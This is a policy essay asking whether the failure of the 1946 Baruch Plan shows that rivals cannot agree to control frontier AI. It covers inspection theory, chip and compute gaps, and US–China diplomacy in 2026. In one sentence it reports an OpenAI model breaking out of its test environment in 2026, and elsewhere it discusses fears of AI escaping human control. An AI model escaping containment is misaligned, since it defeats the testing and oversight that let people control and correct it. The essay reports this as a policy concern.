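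In 1946, Soviet leaders saw atomic inspection as dangerous because inspectors who found their plants could have helped the American air force bomb them. Other governments later accepted nuclear inspectors under different conditions. A technology that seems impossible to inspect may therefore become easier to inspect later, although Vaynman and Volpe describe the barriers for AI as insurmountable "regardless of political conditions".

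Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion also depends on what inspectors would have to examine. They expect inspectors to need access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. A compute cap might require less access, since inspectors would mainly count chips and measure how much their owners used them for training. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Baker, who compared AI with nuclear arms control and thinks verification could become manageable if agreements focused on hardware.

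The two sides also disagree about whether AI has choke points. Vaynman and Volpe say it lacks them, and cite the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek despite American export controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of sensitive goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. These figures show that governments could supervise the production of new chips, but not that they could control the chips and models people already have.

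Even Vaynman and Volpe want rivals to negotiate. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would set standards such as watermarks, separate hardware or isolated networks to keep military AI recognisable. Their precedent is the separation of missiles from space rockets, which the United States and the Soviet Union deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s both countries had moved their long-range missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could easily tell the two apart. The cartel would make military uses of AI easier to see, but it would not by itself stop anyone from building superintelligence.

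Other critics reject the nuclear comparison without rejecting negotiation. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts governments from practical rules for particular sectors.

### Why the 1946 talks would probably have failed anyway

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Besides the order of concessions, they point to inspection, weak American support, Stalin's plans and wider disputes between the two countries.

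American officials needed enough information about the Soviet programme to avoid a surprise, and the first Soviet bomb did surprise them. Soviet leaders saw extensive foreign access to their country as a fundamental risk. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have told the Americans enough without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

Many American officials opposed international control or supported it only weakly. The United States had reduced its forces after the war and could not have defended Europe against a Soviet invasion, so these officials thought they needed the bomb to deter one. They also expected it to give them diplomatic power. Most looked no more than about ten years ahead and were confident of winning an arms race over that period. A joke in wartime Washington held that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase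 because they did not know how to make a suitcase, and in 1948 General Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

Historians believe Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He did not appear to fear the bomb's effects or an arms race, and he thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. He also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

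Meanwhile, the American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Truman's cancellation of wartime aid to the Soviet Union may have hardened Soviet attitudes. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even a signed agreement might soon have collapsed, because monitoring was difficult and politics in either country could have changed.

They list five changes that might have made control possible, and call them the "most distant counterfactuals":

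- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in the world, perhaps under new leaders after Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945.
- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are equal in both conventional and nuclear power, which makes a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
- Policymakers look much further ahead, or fear a nuclear arms race much more.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme with a preventive strike or other coercion.

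A preventive strike would have replaced agreement. Equal power is the condition that best supports the pessimist's conclusion, although Zaidi and Dafoe count conventional forces as part of that power. Greater fear of an arms race would not have required any change in the balance of power, and it is the condition that AI campaigners have the best chance of influencing.

### How much can one failure prove?

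A single failed negotiation is weak evidence that agreement is impossible. Suppose a reader thinks two theories equally likely: that rivals can never agree to control a decisive technology, and that they succeed in one attempt out of five. Failure in 1946 was certain under the first theory and 80 per cent likely under the second, so it should raise the reader's confidence in the first only from 50 to about 56 per cent. If Stalin would have refused any terms, failure was certain under both theories and does not help the reader choose between them.

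The outcome also cannot show how much harm the American monopoly did, because if Stalin alone was enough to make the talks fail, they would have failed even with a smaller American lead.

But the causes were connected. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the structural obstacles tended to produce confusion and weak support for control. The monopoly probably contributed to several of the other causes. It made American officials confident that they could do without an agreement, and Stalin began his crash programme after the United States had bombed Hiroshima. Supporters of an AI treaty therefore cannot dismiss the monopoly as a minor cause.

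Some of the causes, such as Stalin's rule, were specific to the period. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers of 1946 had more directly opposed interests, and knew less about each other, than those of today. The National Institute for Public Policy's account of Chinese aims is much less reassuring. Even if relations improved, governments would still have to decide the order of their concessions and protect their secrets from inspectors, and a country that expected to stay ahead would still have less reason to compromise.

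Concessions should be safer now than they were in 1946 because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or to provide a perfect defence against one, so even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade such a rival. If Fearon is right, a country that accepts limits on its AI risks less than the Soviet Union would have by giving up its bomb programme. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected a rival's AI to defeat its nuclear forces might still refuse limits, or attack the rival's AI programme.

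### When can rivals accept inspection?

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the conflict between transparency and security. Their mathematical model of this conflict also shows when agreement is possible. In the model, state A offers state B better terms in a wider dispute if B does not arm, but B might arm in secret.

In each period, trying to arm costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt does not succeed, A detects it with probability *τ*. An agreement without inspectors can work only if:

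*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

*S* is the value the agreement creates by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict. *G* is how much better off B would be once armed than if A caught it and ended the agreement. The factor *δ*, which is less than 1, gives future gains less weight than present ones. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

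As an invented example, suppose *S* is 2, *G* is 10, *k* is 0.2, *λ* is 0.1, and *δ* is close enough to 1 to ignore. The agreement then works only if A would detect at least one unsuccessful attempt in three. If A's spies and satellites would detect only one in five, B must admit inspectors for the agreement to work.

Inspectors from state A increase the chance of detecting a violation by state B, but they may also find targets for an attack or recruit spies. If this gives A too large an advantage, A will break the agreement to exploit it. For some technologies, there may be no level of openness that both reassures A and keeps B safe.

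The model supports the pessimist's view of inspection, but not the claim that an agreement must wait until the two states are equal. Unequal states can agree if monitoring is good enough and does not reveal too much. They do not have to trust each other, because A can respond quickly if B cheats.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of cases. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for comprehensive arms limits because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. The great powers had more success limiting large warships, whose construction they could verify through espionage. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it was not hiding banned weapons, because it feared that the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could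 monitor from outside. They agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the risk to their security was fairly small.

For AI, this suggests that governments could agree on the number and size of large data centres more easily than on what people compute in them, since the buildings are visible to satellites. Such an agreement would not cover small hidden clusters or secret improvements in software.

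### Why did the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeed?

Boudreaux and colleagues compare the failure of the Baruch Plan with the relative success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. According to Hatz's summary, they argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. They think a similar agreement on AI will remain unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and see the benefits of collective restraint.

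The superpowers had good reason to worry about other countries acquiring nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, that eight more states might have them by 1973. His list included Sweden, Australia and Japan as well as China and India. He expected many others to follow if the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready three years later.

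The success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not show how to persuade a leading country to give up its advantage, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept their bombs and the treaty mainly restricted countries that had none. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous systems away from everyone else, which would be much easier to reach than an agreement to stop their own development.

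Waiting for the conditions that Boudreaux and colleagues describe could also take too long. The superpowers built large arsenals in the nineteen years between the first Soviet atomic test and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An agreement that becomes possible only after two countries have superintelligence would come too late to prevent it.

Rivals in AI may not reach a stable balance. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress stops being valuable. Two equally advanced countries might therefore keep racing, and parity alone would not give them a reason to agree.

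### Better design and later arms agreements

Some supporters of AI treaties think a better design could avoid the Baruch Plan's failure, while Guerreschi would change the way states negotiate. A less ambitious plan might have had a better chance in 1946. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, observes that under the non-proliferation system states adopted the controls they would accept, even though these were not the most foolproof. The consultants of 1946 had rejected weaker controls because they were not foolproof. A treaty designer may have to choose between an effective plan and one that states will accept.

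ControlAI argues that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, which began in 1969, slowed the arms race and showed that bitter rivals could cooperate. Both sides monitored the agreements by "national technical means", such as satellites, which reduced the need for on-site inspectors. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, but it is less helpful for AI because satellites cannot show what a chip is computing.

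Rivals have made many other agreements. In her book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her total includes agreements that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so it overstates how often rivals restrained themselves by choice. The Quincy Institute notes that the nuclear powers reached many agreements during intense distrust, and some during active conflict.

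Vaynman argues that doubt about a rival can even help negotiations. A government that is sure its enemy will cheat sees no point in negotiating. If political change in the rival country makes the government less certain, an agreement with strict monitoring becomes worth the risk. Her example is the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. In late 1986, Soviet officials studied President Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in Congress. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met with him and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate.

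Her theory gives some support to Zaidi and Dafoe's suggestion that the outcome might have been different if Stalin had died in 1945. It also means that an AI agreement could become possible after a change of leaders, even if the balance of technology stayed the same. It does not predict that rivals will always use such an opportunity.

Governments may also sign an agreement because they expect to gain from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of arms control. President Nixon's administration pursued all three in negotiating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A leading country might similarly accept limits on AI that restricted its rival more than itself. Unless the rival expected some other benefit, it would see the offer much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

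Later arms agreements have often broken down. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the parties had abandoned the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and observation flights before Russia suspended the transparency measures of New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023. Even a temporary limit on missiles can reduce danger while it lasts. Limiting AI temporarily would give researchers more time to work on safety, but if the limit ended before they succeeded, the race could resume with better chips.

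These agreements show that rivals can negotiate limits on important weapons, but not that they would accept international ownership, since none of the agreements required it. The 1946 precedent is therefore more discouraging for an international monopoly on AI than for a narrower agreement on data centres or training runs.

### Would earlier talks or a shared fear of AI help?

By the time Baruch spoke, the United States had used the bomb twice and Stalin's crash programme to build one was ten months old. Governments could try to agree on rules for superintelligence before anyone has built it. Giving up a possible advantage should be easier for them than giving up a weapon they already own.

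Starting early also has a drawback, because the danger is less obvious. Negotiators in 1946 knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the accident risks of AI may seem subtle, theoretical or even fantastic by comparison. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that governments are likely to be very uncertain about each other's capabilities before AGI arrives, and could miscalculate as a result. This uncertainty would make it harder to agree on what each country was giving up.

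Fear of losing control of AI could change the bargain more deeply. The pessimistic argument rests on the leader's reluctance to give up its technological advantage. But a leader that believes its own system might escape human control has a reason to slow down regardless of what its rival does, and the rival has a reason to want it to slow down safely. An atomic bomb posed no such danger to its owner, and Zaidi and Dafoe think nuclear accidents are probably easier to manage than accidents with AI.

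This helps only if both governments share the fear. A government confident that it can control superintelligence will still want to build it first, and may suspect that a rival's warnings are an attempt to hold it back. Even a government that fears a technology may choose to race if it expects to win. American officials in 1946 knew how destructive atomic bombs were, but many preferred an arms race to a compromise because they expected to stay ahead.

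## Is anyone's position in AI today like the American atomic monopoly?

The American officials who preferred an arms race in 1946 counted on their atomic monopoly. No country or company has a comparable monopoly on frontier AI. The United States leads China in models, chips and chip manufacturing. Its lead in models is a matter of months, but its lead in manufacturing may last for years.

### The lead in models

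The first American atomic test came 49 months before the first Soviet one. Finke estimates that American AI models led Chinese ones by about seven months in 2026, a seventh of that gap. The Soviet Union had no bomb during that time, whereas Chinese developers already have powerful models. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls some of these models "dangerous", says attackers are using them, and gives this as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead.

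RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones during 2025. Finke's figure suggests that they did not, though outsiders can't measure unreleased models.

A lead in AI models consists mostly of knowledge and skill, which rivals pick up from published research and from the products themselves. A government could not hand it to an international body the way the United States could have handed over Oak Ridge. Because the lead is short, the United States would give up less in a bargain like the Baruch Plan than it would have in 1946, which makes agreement easier. But it would also have less to offer. In 1946 it could promise to share its atomic knowledge in stages, whereas Chinese developers already know most of what they would need to build similar models.

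### The lead in chips

Chips are more like uranium, because a country can run short of them and a supplier can refuse to sell them. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites estimates that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 per cent.

The gap between the largest single sites is wider. According to *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data centre directory, the Chinese company Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) puts this at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would therefore have the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Horinger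 to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

Colossus 2 would finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, in about ten days, and Horinger would finish it in a little under five months. Both estimates are for a site using all its chips for the run, at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume. The real difference would probably be larger, because Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

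Even so, Horinger would finish. A state with fewer chips can often train the same model later, whereas waiting does not help a state that has too little uranium for a bomb. This helps explain how China, with about a fifth of the American compute, can be only months behind in models. A lead in chips matters more once people use AI at scale, for example to run millions of copies of a system that does research, because fewer chips then mean less work done every day.

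### The lead in chip-making

The American side is furthest ahead in manufacture. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would make its total output of computing power roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times as Chinese production grows, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should rise to nine times, so its output would still be about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

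China's share of the world's existing compute is much larger than these figures suggest, partly because Chinese companies have acquired foreign chips. The United States could widen or narrow the gap by changing its export rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 is the best chip that China may buy under licence, according to Bessent, but Chinese companies have ordered few because they are trying to build their own supply. Access to second-rate American chips may therefore be a weak incentive in a negotiation.

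Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". General Groves made a similar judgement about the Soviet bomb and was wrong by about sixteen years. Bessent's view has better support, since Epoch AI's estimates support it and eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders are themselves cautious about the prospect of catching up.

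The American position in chip-making looks somewhat like the atomic monopoly. As in 1946, it makes a bargain harder because a government that expects to stay ahead for years has less reason to share control. But the American position depends on factories in Taiwan, Dutch machines and Korean memory, so an international authority over chip-making would need the consent of several governments whose role had no equivalent in the atomic talks.

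### Private companies and state power

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants that made the material for them, so it could offer both to an international body without asking shareholders. Zaidi and Dafoe listed private ownership first among the differences between atomic energy and AI. They expected companies to keep advancing the science of AI "irrespective of what governments do".

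Events in 2026 weakened that claim. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had asked only for a voluntary framework, under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

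The American government can therefore quickly stop a private company from offering a model. This makes a treaty that limits training or release easier to carry out than Zaidi and Dafoe's account implies. This power helps much less with international ownership. Keeping a product off the market for nineteen days is a small step compared with taking over a company's data centres, models and staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that staying at the frontier until 2030 could take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. An authority like the one proposed in 1946 would have to buy or seize those assets, and either would be harder than transferring plants that a government already owned.

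### How well has the 2021 list of differences held up?

Zaidi and Dafoe drew up the rest of their list in 2021, before ChatGPT. Several of the differences have changed since then.

| Condition | The difference as they saw it in 2021 | Since 2021 | Effect on a 1946-style bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | AI research is more public and international | Weaker | Harder |
| Economic value | AI is already a major commercial technology | Stronger | Harder |
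| Barriers to entry | Lower for AI | Weaker at the frontier | Easier |
| Visible harm | AI's dangers are harder to see, with no Hiroshima | Slightly weaker | Harder |
| Accidents | Harder to manage with AI | Little changed | Easier, if both governments fear them |
| Verification | Harder for AI | Weaker for large sites, stronger for rented compute | Easier for sites, harder for uses |
| Strategic value | No point at which more AI stops being useful | Little changed | Harder |
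| Setting | No recent world war | Little changed | Harder |
| Relations between the powers | Less opposed, and better informed about each other | Stronger on contact, weaker on technology | Easier |

Some of these differences hold only for atomic energy as it was decades after the Baruch Plan. The strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country has a force that can retaliate after any attack, but no country had one in 1946. The United States had fewer than ten bombs at the end of that year, and each additional one mattered. The lack of such a plateau therefore distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons at the time of the later arms treaties, but not in 1946.

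The same is true of part of the difference in verification. Zaidi and Dafoe say that nuclear tests and long-range missile deployments are easy to observe from outside. In 1946 there were no such missiles, and the Soviet Union had no bomb to test.

#### Secrecy and verification

AI research has become more secretive as its commercial and military value has grown, which makes it more like atomic research in the 1940s. But its secrets may not be safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a state's intelligence service would take the fourth or fifth. This secrecy may hide more from the public and allied governments, who would have to debate a treaty, than from the rival it is aimed at.

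Large data centres are much easier to find than the atomic plants that Soviet leaders wanted to hide from American bombers. Epoch AI has published an estimate of Horinger's capacity based on satellite images, its cooling equipment, company statements and information about chips. In Henry Wallace's comparison with a card game, China has already shown part of its hand. Inspectors would reveal less about Horinger's location and size than they would have about those of a hidden Soviet reactor, so China would risk less by admitting them.

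It is harder to find out how people use the chips, especially with cloud computing. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres in other countries, so a count of the chips in China would miss part of what they use. Uranium did not present this problem, because a state could not enrich it remotely in someone else's plant. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses this compute without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese users can rent.

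#### Commercial value and the number of developers

The consultants of 1946 could reserve dangerous work for an international body partly because atomic energy had few paying customers. The most powerful AI systems are among the most commercially valuable, so banning private frontier development would take away products that companies already sell or expect to sell soon. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2026, Xi Jinping called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

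The cost of frontier training makes the leading developers' position more like the American monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote that the barriers to entry are lower for AI than for nuclear technology, which is still true of ordinary AI but has become much less true at the frontier. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2 had four years earlier. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030, to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. One such run would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of power, the output of the largest nuclear power stations. Governments could then focus on five to ten companies, which would make an agreement easier to apply.

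This forecast depends on larger training runs continuing to produce better models. It would matter less if developers learned to spread training over many small sites, or if better algorithms let smaller companies match the leaders.

#### Danger, accidents and diplomatic relations

Officials take AI's dangers more seriously than they did in 2021, and the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 gave them a concrete example. But no AI incident compares with the destruction of a city. The American, British and Canadian leaders issued their joint warning about atomic weapons only three months after Hiroshima. At APEC, President Trump described AI as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Governments also tend to learn what an AI system can do only after a company has trained it, and sometimes only after its release. By the time an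 event convinces them of the danger, it might be too late for a treaty to prevent it.

The American and Chinese governments are in closer contact than the American and Soviet governments were in 1946. Truman and Stalin met only once, at Potsdam in 1945. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and planned a fourth meeting for December. This contact makes misunderstandings less likely, but it has not ended the contest over technology. The new chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

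### What Washington and Beijing say about control

Neither the United States nor China has recently proposed anything like the Atomic Development Authority. Their main agreement on AI dates from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they will hold regular talks on risks and benefits and set up a channel for serious incidents, which some have compared to the Cold War "red telephone". It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

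The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Urgent* (2026), a report of the same agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it artificial intelligence. An agreement about "super intelligence" in this sense is about AI in general, not AI that far exceeds humans, so campaigners should be careful about citing it as an agreement on the latter.

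Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the talks would cover methods of testing AI as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a fuller version of the story, reports him saying that the two countries expect to compare how they evaluate advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

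After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but not what anyone may build, and Bessent said that competition between the two countries would continue.

The two governments disagree publicly on broader rules. At the summit, Trump told the other leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Xi said that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to the official Chinese account (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026)).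 He had said something similar at the White House in September, adding that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026)). In October his foreign minister, Wang Yi, had proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

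In 1946 the United States proposed the stronger controls and the Soviet Union resisted them. Baruch spoke for a president who had endorsed international control. The United States now leads in AI but rejects international regulation, while China asks for common rules. This makes a 1946-style bargain harder, because only the leading country can offer to share its lead.

China's position is more favourable in tone, but China has conceded nothing so far. Wang did not mention inspectors, an international owner or limits on training. A country that is behind in chips also has an interest in rules that would slow the leader or improve its own access to technology. Gromyko likewise called for a ban on atomic weapons when only the United States had any, but his government refused the inspections the Americans wanted. China's statements would be stronger evidence that a bargain is possible if it offered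 to open a site such as Horinger to foreign inspectors.
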